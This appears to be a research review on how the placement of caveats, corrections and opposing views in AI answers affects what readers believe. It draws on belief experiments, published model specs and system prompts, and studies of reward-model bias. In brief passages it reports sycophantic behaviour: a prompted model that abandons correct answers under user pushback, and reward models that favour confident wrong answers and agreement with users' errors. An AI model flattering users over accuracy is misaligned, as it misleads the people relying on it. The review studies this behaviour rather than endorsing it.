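This reader's rating is always the weighted average of everything read so far. The neutral product description counts as a 3, a positive source as a 5 and a negative source as a 1. The reader trusts customers, so the reviews get three times the weight of the description or the summary. If the summary and the reviews are both negative, the final rating is (3 + 1 + 3 × 1) / 5 = 1.4.

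| Content | Order | Rating after each step | Shift caused by summary | Shift caused by reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both negative | Summary first | 3, 2, 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Both negative | Reviews first | 3, 1.5, 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Negative summary, positive reviews | Summary first | 3, 2, 3.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Negative summary, positive reviews | Reviews first | 3, 4.5, 3.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 |

The final rating is the same in both orders, so this reader does not anchor. Yet the summary shifts the rating by 1.0 when it comes first and by only 0.4 on average when it comes second, close to the 0.89 and 0.39 in the experiment. The reviews shift it by an average of 1.5 when they come first and 1.2 when they come second, a much smaller drop. In the experiment, the reviews lost no influence in second place, so the match isn't perfect, but most of the pattern can occur without anchoring.

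The step-by-step changes therefore can't show whether readers anchored on the first source or whether that source had more room to move their opinion. The final ratings could help distinguish these explanations. If people anchor, those who read a negative summary and then positive reviews should end up with a lower opinion than those who read the same material in reverse, whereas both groups should end up with the same opinion if the first source only had more room. The researchers collected these final ratings but tested their hypothesis about order on the changes instead.

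Their statistical model adjusts for the rating people gave just before reading each source, but this doesn't solve the problem because it makes the same adjustment for positive and negative sources. The higher the earlier rating, the more a negative source can lower it and the less a positive one can raise it. The lack of room at the top of the scale might also help explain why negative summaries shifted ratings more than positive ones did.

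The repeated ratings may also have strengthened the effect of order. In Liekefett and Becker's homeopathy experiments, order mattered only when people gave a rating between the two texts, and the shoppers gave one after every step. Someone who reads a whole answer before forming an opinion may be less affected by order.

Participants were also poor judges of what had influenced them. They ranked the AI summary as more helpful than the reviews in 16% of cases, but it shifted their ratings more than the reviews did in about 28%. Studies of whether a closing caveat works should therefore measure what readers believe rather than ask them how much the caveat mattered.

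A third experiment, *From SERPs to Sound* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), varied the order in which 483 people listened to an AI-generated podcast and looked at a search page with a short AI overview, on topics such as gun control and whether obesity is a disease. Attitudes changed more when the podcast came first. But for each participant, the podcast and the page were either both slanted the same way or both balanced, so the experiment can't show whether the first or the last source has more influence when the two disagree. It also measured attitudes only within one session.

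### Disclaimers, uncertainty and opposing arguments

Some researchers have kept the order of an answer fixed and changed what accompanied it. In *To Rely or Not to Rely* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025), 400 people answered two difficult logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They then read GPT-4o's advice, which was often wrong by design, and answered again.

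One group received the advice unchanged. A second group received it with a reminder at the end to verify the information. A third saw highlights on the words the model had generated with the least certainty. The fourth received the reasoning without the final answer, which they had to work out themselves.

On the logic questions, the closing disclaimer was the only addition that made people significantly better at deciding when to follow the advice. Highlighting and withholding the answer both helped people ignore bad advice, but people also tended to ignore more good advice. None of the three improved these decisions for the jars.

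The disclaimer at the end and the highlighting of individual words differed in content as well as position, so position may not explain why the disclaimer did better. The disclaimer asked people to check the advice, while the highlighting showed how probable each word was, and a word can be improbable even when the claim is true. The participants also saw the disclaimer only a few times, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that people may learn to ignore one that appears on every answer.

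In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) tested placement directly by asking 52 people to rate short advisory texts that had no disclaimer, a plain or bold one at the end, or a banner at the top. The disclaimer's position had no significant effect on how much people said it had influenced them when asked right after reading, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

An answer can also include arguments for more than one conclusion. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants guessed, discussed the question with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, and answered again. They knew that the chatbot was usually but not always right. Half of them first read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer.

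The arguments did not reliably improve accuracy. People who read them were 73% accurate, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for the AI model on its own. But they did slightly worse on the Brier score, which measures how far people's stated probabilities are from the truth (0.376 compared with 0.329, where lower is better).

The arguments made people less likely to move toward the model's answer. In an analysis the researchers had not planned, this helped when the model was wrong. But the model was right on three of each person's four questions, so people had few chances to benefit from resisting it. Showing both sides may be more useful when the AI is less reliable or when a wrong answer would be especially harmful.

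People always read the two arguments before talking with the chatbot, and the researchers tested them right after the conversation. The experiment therefore compares including an opposing argument with leaving it out. It doesn't show whether the same argument would have reduced deference as much if people had read it after the chatbot's answer.

### A chatbot that corrects its own error

A correction can also come in a later turn than the mistake. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) had 120 people chat with a friendly chatbot that made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, participants received a correction from the same chatbot, a second chatbot presented as an expert, or a web page.

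Belief in the false statement fell by 2.79 points on a seven-point scale when the chatbot corrected itself, by 3.00 when the expert chatbot corrected it, and by 2.61 when the web page did. These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.638). But with at most 40 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

The source of the correction did affect trust. People rated the original chatbot's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when it corrected itself, compared with 4.79 when the expert corrected it and 4.76 when the web page did. They also considered it more knowledgeable when it corrected itself. Their greater trust could make them more willing to accept its next answer, which helps only if that answer is accurate.

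Sen and Lee varied who made the correction, but every group had the same kind of small talk between the error and the correction. No group received the correction immediately, so the experiment can't show whether the gap made it less effective. The results do suggest that a correction a few minutes later can still work well. The chatbots restated the claim, asked for the user's reasons and challenged those reasons with evidence, which should have helped people connect the correction to the earlier error. The researchers did not test whether the new belief lasted.

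### AI help before or after independent thought

Order can also mean whether people think about a question before or after they consult the AI. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 Americans the role of city council members. In the scenario, a company had contaminated the local water and was offering a settlement if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants used seven documents, some of them irrelevant or untrustworthy, to write an essay explaining whether they would accept the offer.

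Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. Some could use a GPT-4o chatbot throughout, some only in the first third of that time, some only in the last third, and some not at all. The essay score counted valid arguments, references to the documents and judgments about the documents' reliability, minus errors. One-sidedness was the difference between the number of arguments for the offer and the number against it.

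| | AI in first third | AI throughout | AI in last third | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay score, 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| Essay score, 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |
| Documents recalled out of 7, 30 minutes | 2.23 | 2.03 | 2.56 | 2.99 |
| One-sidedness, 30 minutes | 3.79 | 3.34 | 3.42 | 4.41 |

With 10 minutes, people wrote better essays if they had the chatbot from the start than if they had it only at the end. With 30 minutes, the pattern reversed, and the change was significant (p < 0.001). But no two groups' 30-minute essay scores differed significantly, so the experiment is better evidence that early help loses its advantage with more time than that it does harm. People who had the chatbot throughout the 30 minutes did remember significantly fewer documents than those who never had it.

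The one-sidedness scores are the most relevant to counterevidence. People who worked alone for 20 minutes and then used the chatbot made about as many arguments as those who never had it, but their arguments were more balanced. Before using the chatbot, eight of them had argued only against the settlement. They then added an average of about two arguments in its favor, all of which had also appeared in the chatbot's replies. They already had a position, so they could use the chatbot to find what they had missed.

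This result applies to someone who drafts an opinion and then asks a chatbot for objections. It is less informative about someone who asks the chatbot first, because Zhi and colleagues did not control the order of the arguments within its replies. They also tested recall right after the essay, so the people who remembered more documents then may not have remembered more later.

### How much of an answer people read

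Unlike the participants in most correction experiments, users of AI may stop reading before they reach an objection. Suppose a caveat lowers belief in a claim by one point for everyone who reads it, but only 60 of 100 readers reach the end of the answer. A caveat at the end then lowers average belief by 0.6 points. The same caveat placed next to the claim could lower it by nearly a full point, even if position has no effect on how well people remember the caveat.

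In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) used webcams to estimate where people looked as they read AI answers. The data cover 1,336 questions from 59 people, who on average paid more attention to the early part of an answer than to the rest. They reached the end of short answers quickly and went back over what they had read. With longer answers, they spent more of their time near the beginning and progressed more slowly.

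Individual readers differed widely from these averages. Some read steadily to the end, some stopped partway and returned to earlier text, and others barely read the answer. Where people looked also depended on the layout. When two answers appeared side by side, people concentrated on the opening words of the right-hand answer. In the left-hand answer, they looked more at the end of the first line and the start of the next few lines. A warning in the first few words may therefore not get the most attention.

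The study probably overestimates how much ordinary users read, because Chang and colleagues paid people to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation, rate every answer and write a summary at the end. They also removed 24 of the 83 participants after checking how much text each had looked at and how good the summaries were, so the least attentive readers are missing from the results. The study supports putting important objections early, but it does not show how many users reach a caveat in the last paragraph, and it did not measure what people believed.

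Readers are also unlikely to look elsewhere for counterevidence that an AI answer leaves out. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center analysis, which found that Google users were less likely to click on links when the results included an AI summary.

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used an AI model to classify 489,283 pairs of chatbot answers and user replies from real conversations. In about three quarters of the pairs, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of those replies, and in the rest they carried on without visibly questioning it. If a chatbot mentions objections only when users ask, most users probably won't see them.

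The true share of readers who question an answer may be even lower, because the data leave out everyone who read an answer and did not reply. But some users may have checked a claim on another website, which the records would not show. Statements of uncertainty were associated with disagreement and, slightly more strongly, with requests for support. Such statements could prompt people to check, or uncertainty and checking could both just be common on difficult questions. Biswas and Lin recorded whether an answer contained uncertain language but not where it appeared.

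### The missing experiment

Some studies have varied placement and others have followed people for weeks after AI conversations, but none has done both. To test placement directly, a researcher could write an AI answer about vitamin C in three versions, with the trial results before the claims, beside them or at the end. The versions would need almost the same wording. The researcher would randomly assign readers to a version and measure their beliefs right after reading and again some weeks later.

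Such an experiment would need about 540 people in each group at the final test to have an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.17, the larger of the two position effects that Xu and colleagues found for attitudes. If about a third dropped out, as in the month-long headline experiment by Wahlheim and colleagues, it would have to start with more than 800 per group.

An experiment on placement should also separate what people read from what they remember. Half the participants could read the answer normally, while the other half see it one sentence at a time so that they can't skip the objection. If placement matters only for those who read normally, the problem with late objections is that people don't reach them. If it matters for both groups, the order itself affects belief.

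Spoken answers need a separate test because listeners can't skim or look back at an earlier caveat. *Towards Investigating Biases in Spoken Conversational Search* (Pathiyan Cherumanal, Scholer and colleagues, 2024) proposes an experimental setup for studying how spoken search results bias listeners and change their attitudes. It outlines the questions to test but reports no results.

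## What do developers tell models about placing objections, and does the evidence support it?

AI companies publish some of the instructions they give their models. Most of the instructions that affect placement are to put the main answer first and keep caveats short. Anthropic also tells its Claude models to end one-sided content with opposing views. The experiments support leading with the answer, as long as the opening includes any important limits. They give less support to keeping caveats short. Saving opposing views for the end can help or hurt, depending on which side is right.

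### The main answer and its caveats

OpenAI's main rulebook, the Model Spec, publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. The newest version dates from October 29, 2026, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the five values that now organize it, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that this value includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about. A model can meet that requirement by mentioning its uncertainty anywhere in the answer.

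OpenAI removed most of its detailed style guidance in the same update. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar overall, but objected that some of the deleted material, such as an instruction to be curious, was more than style. Guidelines, the document's weakest rules, are still defaults that a model can drop when the context suggests the user wants something else.

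OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* give a clearer idea of the answers it wants. In the entry for February 10, 2026, OpenAI credits GPT-5.2 Instant with "more reliably placing the most important info upfront" when people ask for advice. A March update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced unnecessary caveats, which OpenAI thought could interrupt the flow of conversation.

Anthropic publishes its system prompts, the text it places before each conversation in its Claude apps. In the November 9 version of *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic tells Claude to keep disclaimers and caveats "brief, with most of the response on the main answer". *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated September 1, contains the same sentence. *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic added the sentence after the previous Fable model. Willison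 also concluded that Anthropic leaves crucial parts of the prompt unpublished, so other instructions may affect where caveats go.

Some of Anthropic's rules do specify where in an answer a caveat or note should go. If Fable 5.1 states a figure, name or fact it can't verify, it should say so right next to the claim. When someone asks a factual question about suicide, both models should end by noting that the topic is sensitive and offering to help the person find support. The evidence about fading caveats mostly doesn't apply to this note, because it doesn't cast doubt on the answer.

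Anthropic also has a constitution, a longer document about the character and values it wants Claude to have. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic lists needless caveats among the faults of an over-cautious model. It warns against false balance and wants Claude to speak plainly where the evidence is clear.

Developers have had little outside advice on what to tell models about placing objections. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that little independent guidance exists for writing model specs.

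### Opposing views

If a user asks for an essay arguing that cities should ban cars, Anthropic wants Claude to make the best case that supporters would make and to present it as theirs rather than its own. Claude should then end the response "by presenting opposing perspectives or empirical disputes, even for positions it agrees with". This rule is in both the September prompt for Fable 5.1 and the November prompt for Opus 5.

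The Opus 5 prompt has further rules for politicians and parties. If a user asks who a candidate is, Claude should describe the candidate's background, positions and record, without volunteering arguments for or against them. If the user asks for a critique or a defense, Claude should give it in full, then add a few sentences with the strongest arguments on the other side. Claude should state settled facts plainly and give no verdict on contested matters.

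OpenAI's published rules on opposing views have dealt more with balance than with where objections appear in an answer. According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the company used the February 2025 Model Spec to tell models to assume an objective point of view and to present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* adds that OpenAI prohibited models from steering users by selectively emphasizing or omitting key perspectives. A model could mention an objection and still break that rule, for example by giving it half a sentence after a long argument.

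### Two older rules for human writers

In *.com Disclosures*, its 2013 guide to online advertising, the US Federal Trade Commission, which acts against misleading advertising, tells advertisers to place a disclosure as close as possible to the claim it qualifies. Where practical, they should include the limit in the claim itself. For example, a seller could write "Taken every day, shortens an adult's cold by about half a day" instead of "Shortens colds" with the details at the bottom of the page.

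The Commission reasons that people are more likely to see a nearby disclosure and to connect it with the right claim. It also warns that a disclosure can limit a claim but can't make a false one acceptable. The same principle applies to an AI answer that recommends vitamin C for preventing colds and adds that it doesn't work for most people. The answer should not make the claim at all, because the caveat leaves almost nothing of it.

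Wikipedia's volunteer editors have a similar rule for different reasons. Their policy on neutral point of view discourages separating text by the opinion it supports, as a "Criticism" section often does, and asks writers to fold debates into the main text. Otherwise, readers may take the main text as undisputed and the separate section as doubtful, and the article can turn into an argument between supporters and opponents. A related advice page accepts criticism sections in some articles, such as those about a religion, a philosophy or a political outlook.

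Neither reason depends on what readers remember a week later. The Commission's reason has better support, because people pay more attention to the early part of an AI answer and some don't finish it. Readers can also forget which of several claims a label applied to when it is far from the claim. But placing a correction far from the claim did no clear harm in the experiments where everyone read the correction.

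The reasoning behind Wikipedia's rule is plausible but untested in AI answers. It fits Igou and Bless's finding that readers infer an argument's importance from its position, but they studied the order of arguments, not headings or separate sections.

Anthropic's rule about closing with opposing views applies to a different kind of text than Wikipedia's, although the two rules seem to conflict. An encyclopedia article should inform, but someone preparing for a debate may need a speech that supports one side throughout. Including every objection in that speech would stop it from doing so, so the objections have to go before or after it.

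### How the rules fit each kind of claim

The evidence for a rule depends on whether the claim is false, sound but limited, or open to real dispute.

| Rule | False claim | Sound claim with limits | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the main answer first | Some support | Some support if the opening includes the limit; otherwise a conflict | Untested |
| Keep caveats brief | Conflict if the caveat gives no reason | Untested, but vague caveats are probably weak | Conflict if it shuts out a strong objection |
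| End one-sided content with opposing views | Some support if the requested position is false; conflict if it is true | Untested | Order probably matters little if people read both sides together |
| Put doubts beside the claim | Good practical reasons, weak evidence on memory | Good practical reasons, weak evidence on memory | Untested |
| Fold criticism into the text | Some support for keeping labels with claims | Untested | Untested |

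When a user's question states a false claim, an answer that begins with "no" is in effect a myth-first correction, because the reader sees the claim before the correction. This format did well in the experiments. The answer should explain why the claim is false immediately after the "no", because the effect of labeling a claim false without an explanation faded quickly.

Some questions assume a false claim, such as "How much vitamin C should I take to prevent colds?" A model that replies with a dose puts the requested information first but also reinforces the error. It should correct the premise before discussing doses, since the user may be about to buy vitamin C. In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises.

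Anthropic's rule about opposing views is riskier because it applies whether the requested position is true or false. Ending with the trial results corrects a one-sided case that vitamin C prevents colds. But if a user asks for the case that vitamin C doesn't prevent colds, ending with opposing perspectives could put the false claim last, which is the order the correction experiments give most reason to avoid. Claude could instead use the rule's other option, "empirical disputes", and end with an unsettled question, such as how far the benefit for marathon runners extends to other athletes.

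The influence of even a well-written closing section of objections may fade faster than that of the persuasive case before it, though the effect is small on average. Anthropic partly guards against this by having Claude present the essay as the case its supporters would make, which gives readers a reason for caution throughout. Neither the closing section nor this framing helps people who see the essay after the user has copied it without the surrounding text.

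When a claim is sound but has limits, the limits belong in the same sentence as the claim, as the Commission recommends. An answer that opens with "Vitamin C shortens colds" and gives the size of the effect three paragraphs later could sway readers much as the one-sided summaries did in Xu and colleagues' search experiment.

A caveat can be specific and still meet Anthropic's demand for brevity. "By about half a day" is only one word longer than "The evidence is limited," but it shows readers how much to expect. No experiment has compared these two kinds of caveat in AI answers.

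Anthropic also allows Fable 5.1 to spread an answer over several turns and tell the user there is more to add. This works for background information, but a limitation that affects the user's decision should be in the first reply, because users usually carry on without questioning what they read.

An AI answer should first explain how the evidence compares, then give the strongest points on each side. Anthropic's instruction to give the strongest opposing arguments was written for politics, but it is sound more generally, because a token objection can make the other side look weaker than it is.

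The instruction to add no verdict on contested matters needs to distinguish questions of evidence from questions of values. Claude can let a city's residents judge whether to fund a new stadium, since that depends partly on what they value. But if studies mostly agree on whether past stadiums raised local employment, Claude should report what they found.

In the Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic tells Claude generally not to quote or paraphrase the user's messages, because doing so can seem rude. This rule could interfere with corrections in any of these cases. It should do little harm in an immediate reply, when the user still has the claim in mind. But if the user stated the claim ten messages earlier, the correction should restate it, because corrections that repeated the false claim worked better in the reminder experiments. The rule doesn't stop Claude from restating its own earlier errors.

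A developer could combine the advice in one short instruction:

> Answer the question in the first sentence, and include any limit that would change what the reader does. If you mention a false claim, say it is false in the same sentence or the next, and explain why. If the question is open, say how the evidence compares, then give the strongest points on each side. Leave out caveats that would fit any answer.

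### The vitamin C answer, rewritten

The question in the running example was "Does taking vitamin C every day prevent colds?" An answer that follows this instruction could read:

> Taking vitamin C every day doesn't prevent colds for most people. In trials with more than 10,000 people, those who took it daily were about as likely to catch a cold as those on a placebo, and a gram or more a day worked no better. It did roughly halve the risk for people under extreme physical strain, such as marathon runners. Taking it every day also shortens colds slightly, by about half a day for an adult with a seven-day cold. The evidence is inconsistent on whether it helps once you already have a cold. Adults in one large trial benefited from taking 8 grams when their symptoms began, but seven comparisons showed no consistent effect. Feeling better soon after a tablet is weak evidence that it worked, because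 most colds clear up on their own within days. Vitamin C is cheap and safe, so it's reasonable either to try it or to skip it.

The first sentence answers the question and includes the limit "for most people", so someone who reads only that sentence still gets an accurate answer. The trial result comes next because it is more memorable than a bare "no". The *Debunking Handbook* recommends repeating the fact at the end of a correction, but this paragraph doesn't because it is short and the experiments found no clear benefit from that format.

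The answer mentions the larger dose without first stating the belief that a gram or more protects best. The user didn't raise that belief, and the result corrects it for readers who hold it. The exception for marathon runners comes right after the general result so that athletes don't draw the wrong conclusion.

The second paragraph is there because a reader told only that vitamin C doesn't prevent colds might conclude that it has no effect on them. It states the benefit and its size in one sentence. If the answer opened with the benefit and left the half-day figure to the end, a reader who stopped early would probably expect too much.

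The third paragraph covers the open question, so it starts with the state of the evidence. The successful trial and the inconsistent comparisons share a sentence so that readers don't settle on a view after seeing only one of them. The sentence about colds clearing up gives people another explanation for their recoveries. The last sentence is explicit that either choice is reasonable, so readers don't have to infer a recommendation from the order.

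The earlier versions also mentioned Linus Pauling. This one doesn't, because the user didn't ask about history and a Nobel laureate's support could make the false claim seem more credible. If the user asked why so many people believe in vitamin C, the answer should include Pauling, together with the trial results.

No one has tested this version against the others. Each choice is based on experiments with other texts, several of which measured belief only immediately after reading.

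### What this arrangement costs

The rewritten answer has 142 words, twice as many as the original version with the correction straight after the claims. Much of the extra length comes from covering two more questions. The first paragraph answers the user's question by itself in 58 words. If the answer had to be shorter, the model could drop the third paragraph first, since a person asking about prevention may not have a cold.

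Putting a caveat beside every claim would lengthen an answer much more than qualifying only the claims that would mislead readers. If a 200-word answer makes eight claims and each gets a 20-word caveat, it grows to 360 words, and fewer people may reach the end. If only two of the claims would mislead anyone without a caveat, qualifying just those two adds 40 words and makes the important limits easier to see.

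People may also stop noticing caveats that appear in every answer, as Bo and colleagues acknowledged about their closing disclaimer. A reminder to consult a doctor can go under almost any health answer, so regular users have little reason to read it. But a warning that a supplement interacts with a particular drug gives some readers a reason to act. OpenAI and Anthropic are right to tell models to cut generic reminders, but a model that follows their instructions could also cut specific warnings.

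An answer that tries to be balanced can also give a false claim more support than it deserves. The rewritten answer avoids this by leaving out arguments that vitamin C prevents colds in the general population. It includes the successful trial of 8 grams because whether to take vitamin C for a new cold is still an open question.

If a user asks for a yes or no on a complex or contested issue, Anthropic lets Claude decline the short form, give a fuller answer and explain why. Willison found a version of this permission among the changes in Claude 4.7. But a model doesn't need to decline when a short answer can be accurate. "No, for most people" is enough for the question about prevention. For someone who already has a cold, the model could write "Maybe, but the evidence is inconsistent", which doesn't claim more certainty than the trials support.

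## Could a model be trained on what readers believe a week later?

A developer could reward a model for leaving readers with accurate beliefs a week later, but collecting the data would be slow, and the placement of counterevidence may affect belief too little to justify the effort. Most training on human preferences uses ratings that people give right after reading, which can't reflect what they later forget. Researchers have tested two easier substitutes, collecting feedback after a simulated outcome and using simulated readers, but neither accounts for forgetting.

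### What a preference rating leaves out

Besides giving models written rules, developers train them on people's choices between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model writes two answers to a question and a rater picks the better one. From many such choices, a second model, called a reward model, learns to score answers as raters would. A standard formula converts two scores into the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

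chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

If the reward model scores one answer a point higher than another, raters should prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. The developer then adjusts the original model so that its answers score higher. Some methods skip the reward model and train directly on the raters' choices, but they still depend on when raters choose.

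Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, point out that this training relies mostly on immediate judgments. Such judgments miss any fault that appears only later. In the invented example of the sleeper effect, a closing caveat cancelled the arguments for high doses of vitamin C at first, but not two weeks later. A rater would judge that answer while the caveat still worked. A second answer, with the trial results beside each claim, might get the same score even if its readers stayed doubtful for longer. Hiring more raters wouldn't help, because they would all judge the answers equally early.

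### Why ratings may discourage caveats

Immediate ratings can also favor answers that agree with the reader or sound certain. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used system prompts to create four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They told one to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly agreeable, and one to be strongly agreeable, and gave the fourth no special instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers, the accuracy-first version ended up with 81.9% correct, compared with 59.6% for the default version and 8.7% for the strongly agreeable one.

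In a separate experiment, 200 people each talked with one of the versions about topics such as a four-day workweek. On five-point scales, they rated the accurate version 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, and the default version 4.41 and 4.26. They also found the accurate version less respectful than any of the others. People's confidence in their opinions fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accurate version and 3.6% of those with the default one, though the overall test of this difference was of borderline significance. If raters dislike becoming less sure, they may rate an answer lower because its caveat reduced their confidence.

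Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so their experiment doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers. Their prompts also changed the model's tone, so people may have disliked how it disagreed rather than the disagreement itself.

Reward models have a similar bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on questions with known answers. When the right answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" and the wrong one was stated plainly, the models picked the right answer 22.6 percentage points less often, on average, than when it had no hedge. When both answers were wrong and only one was hedged, they usually scored the confident one higher, although a false statement does less harm if the reader knows it may be wrong.

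On questions they could otherwise get right, reward models also favored answers that agreed with a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time, depending on the model.

The hedge in this test was vague, and a direct correct answer deserves a higher score than a vaguely hedged one. But confident wrong answers should not have ranked above hedged correct ones. A specific limit, such as "by about half a day", might not lose points in the same way.

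Developers may be able to fix part of this bias without delayed tests. Fein and colleagues found a pattern in each reward model's internal activity that distinguished hedged from direct answers, then removed it. The average penalty for hedging a right answer nearly disappeared, and accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. The same method did not fix the bias toward agreeing with users.

### Do reward models favor a position for caveats?

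No study appears to have moved a caveat within an answer and compared reward models' scores. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test, but it covers a single sentence pattern in Mandarin. It changed "not X, but Y" in AI answers to "Y, not X", keeping the same content.

When the correction was accurate but unnecessary, three of five reward models scored the original order higher in 68% to 77% of comparisons that weren't ties. A fourth showed the same tendency more weakly, and the fifth tended to score the reverse order higher. The first three still tended to score the original order higher when Peng and colleagues compared only pairs with equal scores for general quality. Order alone can therefore change the reward, at least within a sentence.

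"Not X, but Y" ends with the true idea, which is the safer order in the correction experiments. But two AI judges favored the pattern just as much when nothing in the context had raised X. For example, a chatbot might write that vitamin C is "not a miracle cure, but a nutrient" to someone who never thought it was a miracle cure. In two public training datasets, the preferred answers were 15% and 27% more likely to contain the pattern than the rejected ones. Training on such data could make models more likely to raise false ideas just to dismiss them, although this comparison can't prove that it does.

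Reward models may also be more sensitive to some parts of a long answer than to others. In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) inserted false or harmful statements into answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens (word pieces). GPT-4o, used as a judge, was worst at detecting errors in the middle. A dedicated reward model from the company Skywork was best at detecting errors near the end. Huang and colleagues suggest that the pairs of texts used to train such models differ mostly in their later parts.

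If the same applies to caveats, the Skywork model might score an answer higher when the caveat is in the last paragraph than when it is beside the claim, even though some readers would never reach the last paragraph. The experiment tested only two models and moved errors, not caveats, so the effect of moving caveats still needs to be tested.

### Scoring the belief that remains

An alternative is to score an answer by how far the reader's belief is from the evidence a week later:

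loss = (belief after a week − probability the evidence supports)²

Suppose the trials support a probability of 0.05 that a daily dose of vitamin C prevents colds in ordinary people. Raters prefer the first of two answers, but a week later its readers put the probability at 0.60, while readers of the second put it at 0.20.

| | Belief after a week | Gap from 0.05 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better-liked answer | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.3025 |
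| Less-liked answer | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.0225 |

Training on ratings would favor the first answer, while training on delayed belief would favor the second.

Squaring the gap has a useful property. If a claim has probability p of being true and a reader believes it to degree b, the reader's expected Brier score is:

p(1 − b)² + (1 − p)b² = (b − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term is the same whatever the reader believes, so the score is best when b equals p. The reward therefore penalizes too much doubt as well as too much belief. If the evidence gives a probability of 0.95 that regular vitamin C slightly shortens colds, an answer that lowers belief in that claim to 0.60 would lose 0.1225.

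The developer should calculate the loss for each reader before averaging. On an open question with a supported probability of 0.5, half the readers might end up at 0.1 and half at 0.9. Their average belief would be 0.5, but each reader's loss would be 0.16.

Asking people how much a caveat influenced them is no substitute for measuring what they believe. In Todkar's experiment, the average influence rating was 3.12 even with no disclaimer, compared with 3.40 for a bold disclaimer at the end.

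A developer would still want answers that people find clear and useful, so the reward could combine both measures:

reward = rating − weight × loss

If the two vitamin C answers have ratings of 0.8 and 0.7, the less-liked one scores higher overall whenever the weight is above 0.36. The weight determines how much approval the developer will give up for accuracy.

A similar reward, based on what a reader believes right after reading, has already worked. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B to write paragraphs that help readers estimate probabilities. The model wrote about the topic of a trivia question, and a simulated reader used the paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers. The reward was the logarithm of the probability assigned to the right answer, so a probability of 0.6 earned about −0.51 and 0.1 earned about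 −2.30.

The trained model learned to include statements such as "I estimate with 75% confidence". Human readers who relied on its paragraphs made better-calibrated estimates than readers of a model trained only for factual accuracy, and their estimates were at least as accurate. The improvement in calibration carried over to science questions and biographies, though Band and colleagues tested those with simulated readers.

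Their readers used the paragraph as they answered, so forgetting didn't affect their answers. The squared gap may also suit human readers better than the logarithm, which gives an infinite penalty when someone assigns zero probability to the truth.

### The experiment this reward needs

Before training a model on delayed belief, a developer should check whether the placement of counterevidence affects what readers believe a week later. The missing placement experiment would give readers the same content in random order and test them right after reading and again a week later. Some readers should take only the delayed test, because answering questions can itself strengthen memory.

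For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Detecting the search-page effect of d = 0.17 would require about 540 people per group, and detecting an effect of 0.10 would require about 1,570. If a third of participants drop out, an experiment with three placements would have to start with about 7,100 people to detect the smaller effect.

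Showing that the effect of order grows during the week is even harder. If different people take the immediate and delayed tests, detecting growth of 0.17 requires about 1,090 people in each of four groups, one for each combination of order and test.

The benefit would probably be much smaller than in the vitamin C example. If beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.25, the gap between 0.60 and 0.20 is a d of 1.6, far larger than any experiment suggests placement alone can produce. A d of 0.17 would move the average belief by only about 0.04. For a reader near 0.20, that would change the loss by about 0.015, whereas the losses for the two invented answers differ by 0.28.

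A reward model could learn from a few readers per answer across many answers, so it wouldn't need hundreds of readers for each one. Liang and colleagues used 10,000 training comparisons for each task. With one reader for each order on 10,000 questions, a developer could detect an average effect of about d = 0.04. But if the same order is better for nearly every question, a written rule would be enough. Training is more useful if the best order varies between questions, and learning that pattern would take much more data.

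### Feedback after a simulated outcome

Liang and colleagues avoid waiting by simulating what happens after someone follows the AI's advice. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a simulated shopper talks to a chatbot and decides what to buy. A language model then generates the outcome, such as whether a television has the 8K resolution the shopper needed. Another model, playing the shopper, rates the chatbot only after this step.

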